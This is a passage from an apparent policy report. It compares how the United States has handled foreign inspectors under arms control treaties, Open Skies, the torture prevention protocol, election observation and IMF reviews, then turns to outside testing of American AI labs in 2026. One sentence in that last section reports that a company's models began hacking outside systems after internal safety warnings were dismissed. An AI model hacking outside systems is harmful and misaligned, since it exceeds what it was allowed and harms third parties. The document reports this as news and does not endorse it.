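Among the nuclear powers, the United States accepted the broadest terms. As of 2004, it alone had adopted the full model text, though it added its exclusion. The Russian and Chinese protocols did not provide for complementary access, and Russia also had a kind of security exclusion. France accepted the standard rule that officials may accompany inspectors if they do not delay them. Britain accepted a narrower version, and said it might allow environmental sampling over wide areas if this helped to detect secret work in non-nuclear countries. Russia and China did not have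 commercial rivals to reassure in the way that Washington did.

The national security exclusion has also been harder for other countries to copy than the American exemptions from chemical inspections. India could pass a law much like section 307 because the chemical treaty gives all its members the same duties, but a non-nuclear member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty has no right to such an exclusion in its protocol.

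But every country can use the ordinary managed access in Article 7. A former official warned the Senate committee that how the United States used these shared provisions would set precedents. He advised the United States to ask, before using one, whether Iran should have the same right and what the IAEA might then fail to find.

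## Why did the United States let Soviet and Russian inspectors into its missile plants?

The United States hosted Soviet and then Russian inspectors from 1988 to 2020 under its missile treaties with Moscow, mainly because it wanted its own inspectors at Soviet missile sites. The treaties also confined both sides' inspectors to listed places and to objects above a certain size. They gave the United States much less freedom to refuse inspections than its agreement with the IAEA, which lets it turn inspectors away without giving a reason.

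### The gates at Magna

The INF Treaty of 1987 banned a Soviet missile called the SS-20. A factory at Votkinsk, near the Urals, had assembled the SS-20 and was still assembling the SS-25, a longer-range missile that the treaty allowed. The two had similar first stages and left the factory in similar canisters and railcars. A satellite would have had trouble telling them apart, so American negotiators wanted inspectors at the factory gate.

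The United States made no missile that anyone could confuse with a banned one, so the Soviets had much less reason to watch an American plant. The Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, a history of the programme, explains that the United States still opened Hercules Plant No. 1 at Magna, Utah, to them "for reasons of reciprocity". The plant had made rocket motors for the American Pershing II missile until June 1987. Both countries would lose the right to watch a plant if the Soviet Union later went a year without assembling missiles that resembled banned ones.

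Each side could station up to 30 inspectors at the other's plant, day and night, for 13 years. The Utah plant was the only American defence plant ever to come under continuous Soviet inspection, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Preparations for INF Portal Monitoring Inspections*. The first 22 inspectors reached Utah on 2 July 1988 and waited until 5 July to start work, out of respect for Independence Day.

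The inspectors never had the right to enter the plant. Before they came, Hercules and the Pentagon's new On-Site Inspection Agency put a double chain-link fence, nine feet high and two miles long, around the 185 acres where the company had made the Pershing motors. Hercules was still making other rocket motors there. The Federation of American Scientists puts the traffic at 400 to 500 vehicles a week.

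The inspectors watched every vehicle that left, but could stop and inspect only those with cargo at least as big as the Pershing II's first stage, 3.68 metres long and 1.02 metres across. The Americans had to declare any vehicle large enough to carry such a load and send it out along a single, specially built road. The inspectors checked the cargo there with a tape measure and a fixed rod. They could also patrol the fence at random times. In December 1989 the two governments cut the minimum length for inspection to 3.25 metres.

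The Americans at Votkinsk had stronger inspection rights because their job was harder. They could X-ray the railcars and, eight times a year, have a canister opened to look at the missile inside. The Soviets were also entitled to an X-ray machine at Magna but chose not to install one, perhaps because they doubted that Hercules was making Pershings.

The inspectors first lived in Salt Lake City apartments. In April 1989 they moved to a new complex with a clubhouse, a swimming pool and a tennis court in the suburb of West Jordan, about eight miles from the plant. The complex cost $1.6 million, according to the Federation of American Scientists, and the Soviets paid for it under the treaty. The inspectors spoke at service clubs and went to sports events, always with American escorts, but could not visit private homes. They initially had to stay within 31 miles of their compound, but the United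 States later let them visit any national park in Utah with an escort.

Senator Orrin Hatch of Utah, who later steered the chemical weapons bill through the Senate, warned in 1988 that the inspectors would be trained intelligence agents and that defence companies within their 31-mile travel zone were at risk. As the last team was leaving in May 2001, he told the Deseret News, a Salt Lake City newspaper, that the monitoring had shown "the ultimate measure of any treaty is verification", and did not mention any spying. The monitoring ended on 31 May, eight weeks before the United States rejected the biological protocol.

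### How the hosts protected their secrets

The fence and the size limit protected most of what Hercules did. Soviet inspectors could only watch if a truck full of documents or small parts drove past. American escorts were always on the site and confirmed every measurement. Brigadier General Roland Lajoie, who ran the inspection agency, said their job was "to make sure they do what they have to, but no more". Some of the escorts assigned to Soviet teams were counterintelligence officers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Teams Ready to Monitor Soviet INF Compliance*.

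American officials also searched the Soviet equipment. When the inspectors' prefabricated control building arrived in July 1988, officials examined it at the airport before sending it on to Magna. Hercules trained all its employees in the treaty and in security precautions.

The treaty also allowed short-notice inspections at other listed sites, and during these the Soviets did go inside the buildings. One site was Plant 19 in San Diego, a 1.6-million-square-foot complex where the defence contractor General Dynamics had made parts for banned cruise missiles. Several other production lines shared the building. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviets at Convair Plant Are Given Red Carpet Treatment* describes how the company coped with the inspection.

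General Dynamics got four hours' notice of the inspection. The first call came at 3:30 on the morning of 3 July 1988, and the Soviets landed three hours later. They split into two or three teams and searched the plant with tape measures, clipboards and scales, but could look only at objects within the treaty's size limits. If they wanted a box opened and the company refused, an American took two photographs of it with a Soviet instant camera, and these went into the final report, so Moscow would have a record of the refusal.

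George Roos, the executive in charge, took Russian lessons and wrote a detailed plan for the visits. He decided to treat the inspectors as distinguished guests, serving them charcoal-broiled swordfish and giving them San Diego Zoo T-shirts, but General Dynamics turned down their request for vodka. About 100 people took part in each inspection, including officials and company staff. The Pentagon reimbursed the company, and production continued during the second and third visits.

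The government also rehearsed, holding a practice inspection at an Alabama missile depot in 1988. When a Soviet reporter there asked where the nuclear warheads were, an American colonel replied, "You're not entitled to see them, and I'm not obliged to discuss them," according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Holds a Dry Run for Soviet Inspection of Missile Facilities*. The colonel could refuse much more easily than an escort at a chemical plant could, because warheads were not on the treaty's list, whereas a chemical inspector may have a legitimate reason to look inside almost any tank.

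The United States carried out more inspections under the treaty than it hosted, because the Soviet Union had many more missile sites. The Los Angeles Times (1989) reported that by June 1989 American teams had conducted 245 inspection missions in the Soviet Union and Eastern Europe, while Soviet teams had conducted 97 in the United States and Western Europe.

### START and New START

START I, which took effect in December 1994, widened the inspections from a banned class of missile to the long-range forces that both countries were keeping. It had 12 types of inspection, which the Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* describes in detail. Some took place once, such as the baseline visits that checked each side's first declaration. Others continued every year:

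- up to 15 visits to check updated data or look at "suspect sites" that the treaty listed by name
- up to 10 inspections to confirm that a missile carried no more warheads than its type was supposed to
- up to three visits to sites that had left the treaty's list

Washington again opened an American plant to get inspectors into Soviet ones. It wanted to count mobile missiles as they left Soviet factories, but it had none itself. It therefore classed its Peacekeeper missile as mobile, though it never deployed the missile that way, and offered to let the Soviets monitor a gate at the Peacekeeper plant in Promontory, Utah. Russia's right to monitor the plant lapsed in April 2001, after the United States stopped making the missile. *Continuous Portal Monitoring under the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START)*, a fact sheet from the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency, suggests that Russia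 never used that right.

After Magna closed a month later, Americans kept monitoring the gates at Votkinsk until December 2009, although no Russians were permanently stationed in Utah. The next treaty, New START, dropped portal monitoring.

New START allowed each side 18 short-notice inspections a year. Ten were "Type One", at missile, submarine and bomber bases, and eight were "Type Two", at places such as storage and repair sites that held only weapons not in service. On a Type One visit to a missile base, the Russian team could choose one missile and count its warheads. The Americans could cover the warheads to hide their design, but had to cover each one separately so the Russians could still count them.

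Each country used all 18 of its inspections in 2011, and they tracked each other's pace closely. Rose Gottemoeller, the State Department's acting arms control chief, told reporters that when the Russians announced an inspection, the Americans would announce one about a day later, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. The two sides carried out 328 inspections in all, exactly the total they would have reached by using their full quotas for nine years and then doing two each in 2020, the figure SIPRI gives for that year. The United States therefore probably hosted 164.

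In March 2020 the two governments halted inspections because of the pandemic. On 8 August 2022 the United States announced that it would send a team to Russia, and Russia responded by exempting all its sites from inspection. Russia argued that American visa and travel restrictions kept its inspectors from flying to the United States, but the State Department denied this. In February 2023 President Putin suspended Russia's participation, accusing the United States of seeking to inflict a "strategic defeat" on his country. *The United States Accuses Russia of Not Complying with New START Treaty* (2023) gives both sides' legal arguments and records the American view that the suspension was invalid.

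The United States then closed its own sites to Russian inspectors. The State Department's *U.S. Countermeasures in Response to Russia's Violations of the New START Treaty* (2023) announced that from 1 June the United States was revoking the inspectors' visas and the clearances for their aircraft. This changed little in practice because Russia had not announced a visit since February 2020. The department called the step reversible and offered to resume inspections if Russia did.

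No inspections have replaced those of New START since it expired in February 2026. Putin had offered to keep to its limits for another year without resuming inspections, but President Trump did not accept, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor* (2026). Each side now relies mainly on satellites, and the European Leadership Network notes that the treaty's ban on interfering with them has also ended. In November 2026 Trump, Putin and President Xi Jinping of China promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no timetable and announced no arms control talks, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

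Some arms control specialists no longer count on inspectors returning. The Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections Without Inspectors* proposes an interim agreement that would keep New START's limits, resume data exchanges, and verify both with satellites and other remote sensing. This would avoid the question of who may enter American bases, but satellites cannot count the warheads inside a missile.

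### Russian aircraft over American territory

The United States also let Russian aircraft photograph its territory. The Open Skies Treaty, signed in 1992 and in force from 2002, allowed its members to fly unarmed observation planes over one another's entire territory. An overflight needs the host's agreement, even though nobody visits a site. By October 2019 the members had made 1,500 flights, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Open Skies Treaty* (2020). A host could restrict a flight for safety reasons but could not put a secret base off limits.

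Some members of Congress disliked the Russian flights over the United States. Secretary of State Mike Pompeo complained in May 2020 that Russia was filming American infrastructure to target it with precision weapons. His complaint was more about the treaty than about Russian cheating, since the treaty opened all territory to the cameras. The Russian Foreign Ministry replied that Washington itself had insisted on this access, with the Soviet Union in mind, while "forgetting about the principle of reciprocity".

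The administration also complained that Russia was breaking the rules. Moscow had barred flights within 10 kilometres of its border with two breakaway regions of Georgia, and in September 2019 it refused part of an American and Canadian flight over a military exercise. Russia had its own complaints. The European Leadership Network (2020) lists a dispute over stopover airfields for Russian planes, and the defence publisher Janes (2020) adds American limits on altitude and on flights over Hawaii and the Aleutian Islands.

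The United States left the Open Skies Treaty on 22 November 2020, against the wishes of many allies and of President-elect Joe Biden. In *U.S. Completes Open Skies Treaty Withdrawal*, Reif and Bugos (2020) quote Pompeo's claim that the country was "more secure because of it". Russian planes could no longer fly over the United States, but Moscow said it expected to keep photographing American bases in Europe. It also told the remaining members not to share their pictures with Washington.

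### Which conditions mattered?

Five features of the missile inspections might explain why the United States accepted them. All five were present at Magna, so we cannot tell from that case alone which ones mattered. Cases where one was missing are more useful, though most also differed from Magna in other ways.

| Condition | A case without it | What the United States did |
|---|---|---|
| Strict reciprocity | New START after Russia refused inspectors | Revoked Russian inspectors' visas |
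| Countable objects | The Russian visit to Pfizer in 1994 | Hosted it, but the drug industry turned against such visits |
| Few sites | The 1987 proposal for missile inspections anywhere | Withdrew its own proposal |
| Defence contractors as hosts | Routine inspections of chemical companies | Admitted inspectors, three years late |
| American access in return | IAEA inspections | Admitted inspectors, but kept a right to refuse them |

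The number of sites seems to have mattered a great deal. The 1987 proposal covered the same missiles and would have bound both countries equally, yet Washington dropped it. Open Skies is the main evidence against this, since the United States opened its whole territory to observation flights for 18 years. But the flights could observe only what was outdoors, and the host country knew in advance when they were coming.

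Countable objects made disputes easy to settle. An escort can check whether a rocket stage is longer than 3.68 metres without explaining what else the factory makes. At Pfizer, the Russians wanted to know what the work was for, which is much harder to show without revealing how the company does it. The Pfizer visits shared the missile inspections' other advantages, reciprocity and a small number of sites, but these were not enough to win over the pharmaceutical industry.

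The hosts' status as defence contractors probably mattered least. Hercules and General Dynamics depended on the Pentagon for business and already had security staff, which must have helped. But chemical companies had neither advantage, and they were often more willing to compromise with inspectors than their government escorts were.

Reciprocity affected how American officials treated inspectors day to day, as well as whether they agreed to host them at all. Soviet officials at Votkinsk often brought up the treatment of their inspectors at Magna, Utah, and the Federation of American Scientists reports that the American commanders at Votkinsk often flew to Utah to see for themselves. If an escort in Utah had refused to lend a Soviet inspector an electrical adapter, an American in Votkinsk might soon have gone without one. OPCW inspectors who were refused an adapter at an American site had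 no such leverage, because the OPCW has no territory on which to retaliate.

The access the United States gained in return is hard to separate from reciprocity, but the two differ when equal rights are worth more to one side. The United States badly wanted to know what was leaving Votkinsk and was willing to open a plant in Utah that gave the Soviets little useful information. It expected to learn much less from the biological protocol, which offered every member the same rights, and turned it down. By 2020 it also had less to gain from Open Skies than most of its allies did, because it had better satellites.

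## What best explains American resistance?

The contrast between the missile treaties and the biological protocol suggests that simple self-interest explains American resistance, but scholars and officials have offered at least four other explanations, and each fits some of the arms control cases. Cases involving places with few military or commercial secrets, such as prisons, polling stations and bank regulators' offices, help distinguish among the explanations.

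### Five explanations

Sovereigntists hold that international bodies should have no authority over American territory, law or officials. John Bolton made this case in *Should We Take Global Governance Seriously?*, a 2000 law journal article, a year before he became under secretary of state. The political scientist Jeremy Rabkin has argued that constitutional government depends on a sovereign state that, unlike an international body, answers to its own voters. Michael Ignatieff, in *American Exceptionalism and Human Rights*, names both men among the scholars whose nationalist view of international law had influential support inside the George W. Bush administration. If sovereigntism is the cause, the United States should refuse international inspectors even when their visits would be little burden, and it should resist most when sovereigntists hold office.

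The law professor Peter Spiro named this school in a critical 2000 article, *The New Sovereigntists*. He wrote that its members claim international law is vague and intrusive, its makers are unaccountable, and the United States can opt out whenever it likes. Spiro thought the last claim especially mistaken, because a country that trades everywhere is harmed by staying outside rules that everyone else follows. The chemical treaty, for example, limits trade with non-members. Stewart Patrick later predicted in *U.S. Sovereignty at Bay* that sovereignty could become the most contentious issue in American foreign policy this century.

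A second group of writers blames the Senate. A treaty needs a two-thirds vote, committee chairmen can delay it, and scheduling a debate normally takes the consent of all 100 senators. Krepon and colleagues argue that these rules did more damage in the 1990s because the Senate had changed. Fifty-five seats changed hands in ten years, and the newcomers were mostly less interested in foreign affairs. The chairmen of the Foreign Relations, Armed Services and Intelligence committees all voted against the chemical treaty, although 84% of Americans in a 1997 poll supported it. If this explanation is right, resistance should come from the Senate and be strongest when the parties are far apart and an opponent of the treaty chairs the committee handling it.

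Writers on American exceptionalism ask instead why the United States resists rules that it often wrote itself. Ignatieff describes three habits. The United States joins agreements but exempts itself from parts of them, it judges itself and its friends more leniently than its enemies, and its courts ignore foreign rulings. He thinks no other democracy does all three to the same extent. He attributes the pattern partly to a sense of mission, in which Americans see human rights as their own values to export and so believe they have nothing to learn from outside inspectors.

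Harold Koh's *Foreword on American Exceptionalism* (2003) treats double standards as the most destructive form of exceptionalism. In *The American Prospect*, Koh warned that insisting on them makes the United States look contemptuous of the partners whose help it needs. If this explanation is right, Washington will demand inspections abroad and seek exemptions at home even when it has no secrets to protect.

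Andrew Moravcsik, in *Why Is U.S. Human Rights Policy So Unilateralist?*, doubts that national culture explains much. Americans disagree about human rights treaties along party lines, so they can hardly share one attitude to them, and he knows of no study showing that they are more inward-looking than the French or the Chinese. He points instead to American power, a stable democracy, conservative politics, and institutions that let small groups block a treaty. Stability matters because new democracies accept outside courts as protection against a future dictator, while old ones think they don't need that protection and see only the drawbacks.

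The simplest explanation is that inspectors might see secrets. Military secrets could be exposed at sites with stealth aircraft or biodefence laboratories, and commercial secrets could include chemical processes and engineered microbes. The National Center for Public Policy Research's *The Case Against the Chemical Weapons Convention* (1997) warned that as many as 8,000 companies faced new reporting requirements and could lose confidential information, and cited the government's own trial inspections as grounds for concern. If secrecy explains the resistance, the United States should limit inspections most where the secrets are most valuable, and object little where it can hide them from inspectors.

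The last explanation is that the United States gains less from inspections than other countries do. Former defence secretary Dick Cheney made this argument in a letter to the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations in April 1997. He wrote that the countries most likely to obey the chemical weapons treaty would probably never threaten the United States, while the governments that posed a threat were likely to cheat even if they joined. An open society that intends to comply therefore reveals a great deal to inspectors and learns little from the same inspections elsewhere.

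If Cheney's argument applied to all inspections, it would rule out almost any treaty. Its strength depends on how likely inspectors are to catch cheating. In the missile treaties, the main threat to the United States was also its main treaty partner, and a missile stage is hard to hide from inspectors at the only gate it fits through. If this explanation is right, Washington will accept inspections when they are likely to expose an adversary's cheating and resist them when they are not.

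### How the explanations fit the arms control cases

The table gives a rough judgement of how well each explanation predicts what the United States did.

| Explanation | Chemical | Biological | Nuclear | Missile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sovereigntism | Partly: joined, but let the President refuse inspectors | Well: rejected the whole system | Partly: admitted the IAEA, but kept the final say | Little test: no international body |
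| Senate politics | Well: the Senate wrote or passed the main limits | Poorly: the draft never reached the Senate | Poorly: the executive wrote the exclusion | Well: the Senate had little objection |
| Exceptionalism | Well: demanded inspections, then limited its own | Partly: rejected the system for everyone | Well: kept an exclusion that most members cannot have | Poorly: accepted nearly equal terms |
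| Secrets | Partly: some limits protected no secret | Well: biodefence and drug companies | Well: excluded weapons work | Well: a fence and size limits hid most of the plant |
| Unequal gain | Partly: joined despite Cheney's argument | Well: expected to catch few cheats | Partly: joined mainly to persuade others | Well: wanted access to Votkinsk |

Protecting secrets and unequal gain are the best explanations, but neither fits every case well. No secret was at risk when American escorts refused to lend an inspector an electrical adapter. Unequal gain doesn't easily explain why the Senate approved the chemical treaty after hearing Cheney's objection. But the United States had already decided to destroy its own chemical weapons, so the treaty required little of it beyond inspections, and in return bound Russia to destroy a larger stockpile.

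Senate politics explains the chemical case. When the treaty stalled in 1996, Adams blamed a Republican Senate that did not want to give Clinton an election-year victory, the administration's poor drafting of the implementing legislation, and constitutional doubts. He notes that the chemical and drug manufacturers' associations both supported the treaty, so trade secrets can't have been the main obstacle.

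The 1988 vote on the INF Treaty shows how much the chairman matters. Jesse Helms fought that treaty too, but he was not chairman because his party was in the minority, and the Senate approved it 93 to 5. Krepon adds that senators unanimously approved an agreement on conventional forces in Europe in May 1997, within weeks of the fight over the Chemical Weapons Convention. That comparison is weaker because the agreement's inspectors visit sites in Europe and have no right to inspect sites in the United States.

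Senate opposition cannot explain decisions in which the Senate had no part. Moravcsik writes that presidents rarely, if ever, held the country back from human rights treaties and that the opposition has come from the Senate since the 1950s. In arms control, however, the executive branch rejected the biological protocol and wrote the national security exclusion. Donald Mahley predicted that the Senate would defeat the protocol, but an official who dislikes an agreement for other reasons can make the same prediction.

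The explanations also overlap, because one person can object for several of these reasons at once. The Heritage Foundation's *A Bad Deal for America* argued that the chemical treaty would deceive law-abiding countries, which is an argument from unequal gain. It also objected to inspections by international bureaucrats, which is sovereigntism. It proposed a new treaty, modelled on the nuclear one, that would let the United States keep chemical weapons and exempt it from inspections, which is a clear case of exceptionalism.

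### Prison visits

In 2002 the United Nations was finishing a protocol to the Convention against Torture, a treaty the United States had already joined. Under the protocol, international and national inspectors would regularly visit prisons and other places of detention. The protocol would bind only the countries that ratified it.

A UN council approved the text in July over American objections. According to RFE/RL (2002), the American delegate, John Davison, said parts of the text conflicted with the Constitution's rules on search and seizure. He also called it "overly intrusive" for a federal country, because inspectors could enter a state's prisons without the state's approval. Supporters replied that ten years of negotiation had already added protections for host countries, including advance notice and confidential reports. The United States tried and failed to reopen the talks, then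 abstained.

By November the Americans had different objections, recorded in the United Nations' *Social Committee Text Provides for 'Regular Visits'*. Their delegate doubted that the visits would work, since inspectors could not make targeted visits and could do little to follow up. He said the text lacked the broad agreement that a human rights treaty needs. He also objected to funding the treaty from the UN's regular budget, because countries that stayed out would have to pay. The United States proposed that only countries that joined should pay, and lost by 98 votes to 11. Canada answered that the regular budget normally paid for the main human rights treaties, and that this helped poorer countries to join.

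On 18 December the General Assembly adopted the protocol by 127 votes to 4, with 42 abstentions. Only the Marshall Islands, Nigeria and Palau voted with the United States.

American officials called the protocol too intrusive in July and too weak in November. Mahley had made the same two complaints about biological inspections a year earlier. They are compatible, because a visit can burden an honest government and still fail to catch a dishonest one. Rory Mungoven of Human Rights Watch answered that visits could work well where a government admitted it had a problem with torture and wanted help, as he said of Mexico, one of the protocol's champions. This is a good answer, but it doesn't really apply to arms control, because a government hiding nerve agent doesn't want inspectors to find it.

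Secrecy can't fully explain why the United States voted in 2002 against letting other countries have the protocol. Most prisons hold few secrets that would interest a foreign government. American officials did have secrets to protect at the centres where they held Taliban and al-Qaeda prisoners, which the visits could have included, but they could have kept inspectors out by not joining the protocol. Cost might explain the vote, since the United States was the largest contributor to the UN budget. Officials may also have worried that a widely accepted protocol would bring pressure to join, or they may simply have disliked the idea of an international inspection body, as sovereigntism predicts.

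Exceptionalism fits in one respect, because the protocol allowed no reservations and the United States could not have joined with an exemption. Moravcsik notes that the United States also stayed out of the International Criminal Court and the landmines treaty, which have the same rule. But it did join the chemical treaty, which forbids reservations to its articles.

### Foreign observers at polling stations

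There is even less to keep secret at a polling station. The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), to which the United States belongs, sends observers to its members' elections. *USA denies OSCE access to voting stations* (Bloed, 2012) reports that they had observed American elections since 2002 without significant trouble. The final report of the OSCE's election office, OSCE/ODIHR, records that the American government invited them to observe the 2012 election.

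Two weeks before the vote, Texas attorney general Greg Abbott threatened to prosecute the OSCE's observers. In a letter quoted by The Texas Tribune (2012), he wrote that Texas law did not authorise them to enter a polling place, and that staying within 100 feet of an entrance might be a crime. He said it was unclear what their monitoring was for, and complained that they had met groups opposed to the state's voter identification law. He also promised on Twitter to bring charges against "UN poll watchers", although the OSCE is not part of the UN.

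The head of the OSCE's election office, Janez Lenarčič, complained to Secretary of State Hillary Clinton. In a letter quoted by Courthouse News, he called the threat unacceptable and said that the United States had an obligation to invite observers. Abbott then wrote to Clinton himself and insisted that the observers would follow the same rules as everyone else (The Texas Tribune, *Battle Between State, Election Observers Continues*, 2012).

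Other Texas officials were calmer. The secretary of state, Hope Andrade, praised the state's long relationship with the observers, though she too was anxious that no one call their work an "inspection". The director of elections had already told the team that state law kept them out of polling places, and they had accepted this. Abbott's threat therefore changed very little for the observers and was probably meant mainly for Texas voters.

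State law was the more serious obstacle, and not only in Texas. An AFP report on Tengrinews, *International observers cite 'concerns' in US vote*, names Pennsylvania as another state that denied the observers access. Alaska and Tennessee offered restricted access, which the OSCE turned down. Eight years later, the State Department invited observers from the Organization of American States, but the OAS (2020) still had to ask fourteen states and the District of Columbia separately for permission.

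Secrets and unequal gain explain little here. Sovereigntism fits Abbott's language, but it doesn't explain laws that bar anyone without an official role from the polls, whether American or foreign. The Senate had no part in the dispute, but a broader version of the Senate explanation works well. The American government had invited inspectors to places it did not control, and the officials who did control those places had their own voters to please. Moravcsik's point about decentralised institutions applies as easily to these officials as to the Senate.

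### The IMF's review of American finance

In 1999, after a financial crisis in Asia, the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank began reviewing the strength of countries' financial systems. Visiting experts test whether banks could survive a shock and whether regulators follow international standards. The experts ask a government to share its records much as international inspectors do, although they are not checking whether the country has kept a promise.

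The programme was voluntary, and the United States did not agree to take part until 2006, according to a Treasury notice reprinted by DerivSource. The experts visited in October 2009 and February 2010, and the IMF's *Financial System Stability Assessment* (2010) is dated 9 July 2010. The first review of the United States thus came eleven years after the programme began. Britain, Germany, Japan and France had all finished theirs by 2004.

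Public statements by American officials about why they waited are hard to find, so any explanation is partly guesswork. The United States had little reason to fear the IMF, where its share of the votes gives it a veto over major decisions. Before 2007, American officials may well have thought that their country, with the world's largest financial system, had nothing to learn from visiting experts. That belief would fit both unequal gain and the attitude Ignatieff describes, and this case cannot show which explanation is right. Secrecy may also have been a reason, because regulators hold confidential data about banks, but other countries' regulators hold the same kind of data and let the experts in years earlier.

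The American government cooperated once the review was under way. The IMF published eleven of the supporting documents early, in May 2010, at the government's request. A study for the IMF Independent Evaluation Office found that the review's main messages largely agreed with the American authorities' own views. Later in 2010 the IMF made such reviews compulsory every five years for the countries with the most important financial systems, including the United States, so American reluctance delayed the review but did not secure a lasting exemption.

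### Do other powers behave differently?

Great powers generally avoid international bodies that might judge them. Moravcsik lists the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, China, Brazil, Mexico and India among the countries that have tended to avoid formal human rights enforcement. Stable democracies have done the same. When European governments drew up their human rights convention after the Second World War, Britain, the Netherlands, Sweden, Denmark, Norway and Luxembourg opposed compulsory enforcement, as did Greece, Turkey, Spain and Portugal.

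The prison protocol allows a direct comparison because governments voted on the same text. The UN General Assembly's *Optional Protocol to the Convention against Torture* (2002) records that China, Russia, India and Japan abstained in the December vote, while Britain, France and Germany voted in favour. Eight countries had voted against the protocol in committee six weeks earlier. By December, five of them, including China, Cuba and Syria, had switched to abstaining, and Israel had switched to voting yes. Of the eight, only Nigeria and the United States still voted no. Doubts about the protocol were therefore common among large countries, but the United States was unusual in continuing to vote against it.

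Britain is the most useful comparison for the secrecy explanation. It has nuclear weapons, a biodefence laboratory and a large drug industry, yet it supported both the biological protocol and the prison visits. Having secrets evidently doesn't force a country to reject inspections. But Britain is much weaker than the United States, and weaker countries gain more from rules that also bind stronger ones. Its government also normally controls Parliament, so ratifying a treaty doesn't require two-thirds of the votes in a chamber the opposition may control.

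The United States has been more open to nuclear inspections than its rivals Russia and China, which accepted narrower protocols. Ignatieff judges that the United States keeps its treaties about as well as other democracies do, though its breaches matter more because of its power. He counts among those breaches a failure to cooperate with UN human rights investigators who wanted access to American facilities.

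American resistance is therefore fairly normal for a strong state but unusual for a democracy. It stands out most because the same government has pressed so hard for inspections elsewhere. China has also resisted inspectors, but unlike the United States, it did not demand throughout the 1980s that they be allowed to go anywhere.

### Which explanations carry most weight?

Unequal gain best explains whether the United States accepts an inspection system at all. It explains why the country accepted inspections under the missile treaties but rejected the biological protocol, and why the Obama administration refused to reopen the biological talks even though sovereigntists were no longer in office.

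Protecting secrets matters most once the United States has decided to take part. It explains the fence at Magna, the exclusion of weapons laboratories from the Additional Protocol and the worry about samples. It explains little about the prison vote and nothing about the election dispute.

The Senate's role explains the form and timing of many of the limits on chemical inspections. More broadly, many Americans outside the executive branch can delay or block an inspection, including senators, state officials, judges and company owners. This broader explanation covers Texas and most of the chemical case, but not the decisions that presidents made by themselves.

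Sovereigntism seems to have had its strongest effect in 2001 and 2002. Another administration might have rejected the biological protocol but kept negotiating, and it might have had doubts about the prison protocol but abstained. Exceptionalism describes the record accurately but is harder to credit as a separate cause, because most of that record would follow from a powerful country protecting its secrets and weighing its gains.

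The causes are hardest to separate in the case of the biological protocol. In July 2001 the United States had sovereigntists in office, secret biodefence projects, a hostile drug industry and a sound technical argument that the inspections would catch few cheats. Any one of these might have been enough to defeat the protocol. Officials emphasized the technical argument most, but they would have had reason to do so whatever their real motive.

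Secrets and unequal gain are also hard to separate in general, because Washington weighs the secrets an inspection could expose against what it could learn in return. It may turn down an inspection because of either concern, and its officials will usually mention both.

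## Who can look inside American AI labs today?

The American government and a British institute both test the most advanced American AI models, with the consent of the companies that make them. Private auditors are due to join them under an accord that six companies signed in September 2026, but the companies face no penalty for ignoring it. No international body has a general right to enter an American AI laboratory. In theory, OPCW inspectors could enter one through a challenge inspection if a government suspected the laboratory of helping to make chemical weapons, but the President could use section 307 to refuse the inspection.

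Outsiders can have access to a model, to a company's records or to its premises. Testers with access to a model give it questions and tasks and watch what it does. They can often do this remotely, so the company doesn't have to hand over the model weights. Records include training logs, safety reports and internal emails. Access to premises means visiting offices and data centres and talking to staff.

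A test shows what a model can do, but not whether the company is withholding a stronger one or whether its managers ignored a warning. On 29 September 2026, for example, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The newspaper had seen company emails, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, an article from a privacy professionals' association.

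| Who looks | Model | Records | Premises | May the company refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US government testing centre | Yes | Some information-sharing | Not mentioned | Yes, at some risk |
| Auditors under the September accord | Probably | Probably | Not specified | Yes |
| UK AI Security Institute | Yes | Not specified | Not specified | Yes |
| European Commission | Yes | Yes | Not in the United States | Only at the risk of a fine |
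| China, through the incident channel | No | No | No | Does not apply |

### American government testers

The Commerce Department's testing centre has the most experience. On 5 May 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, in addition to earlier partnerships that it had renegotiated. *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the announcement from the centre's parent agency, NIST, reports that the centre has done more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models.

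Companies often give the centre models with the safeguards reduced or removed. This lets testers check for dangerous abilities that the safeguards could hide, such as explaining how to make a nerve agent. Officials from other agencies can take part in the testing, and the agreements allow it to happen in classified settings. The announcement describes access to models and some sharing of information, but doesn't mention visits to offices or data centres.

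In June President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) describes it as part of a policy of removing "onerous regulations". According to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), the order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order expressly disclaimed any licensing requirement.

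In practice, the government was more forceful. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners, to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic could offer them again from 1 July. OpenAI limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. Lawfare's analysis calls the result a de facto licensing system.

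This was not an inspection, because officials did not need to enter Anthropic's offices. But it makes the testing agreements less voluntary than they look, because a company that declined to show the government its next model would have reason to fear an export order.

The government has kept the new framework secret, so it is hard to say how far it goes. It could cover records or premises without the public knowing. CBS News reported that the administration finalised the framework in August and had still not published it on 10 September. Officials were still refusing to release information about it in early November, according to The Information.

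The testing centre's independence is also in doubt. Its new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, uses the President's preferred term for AI. The Associated Press found that a White House office had recently asked the centre's staff to report to it informally, according to PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). Foreign governments might therefore hesitate to rely on the centre's results, much as they would have doubted an American laboratory's analysis of an American chemical sample.

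American law enforcement has the strongest access. With a warrant, the FBI can search an AI company's premises and seize its records, as it can at any other business. But a criminal search needs probable cause, so it normally comes after something has gone wrong. Trump named the FBI, the Justice Department and the CIA as the agencies that would deal with misuse of the models.

### The accord of 29 September

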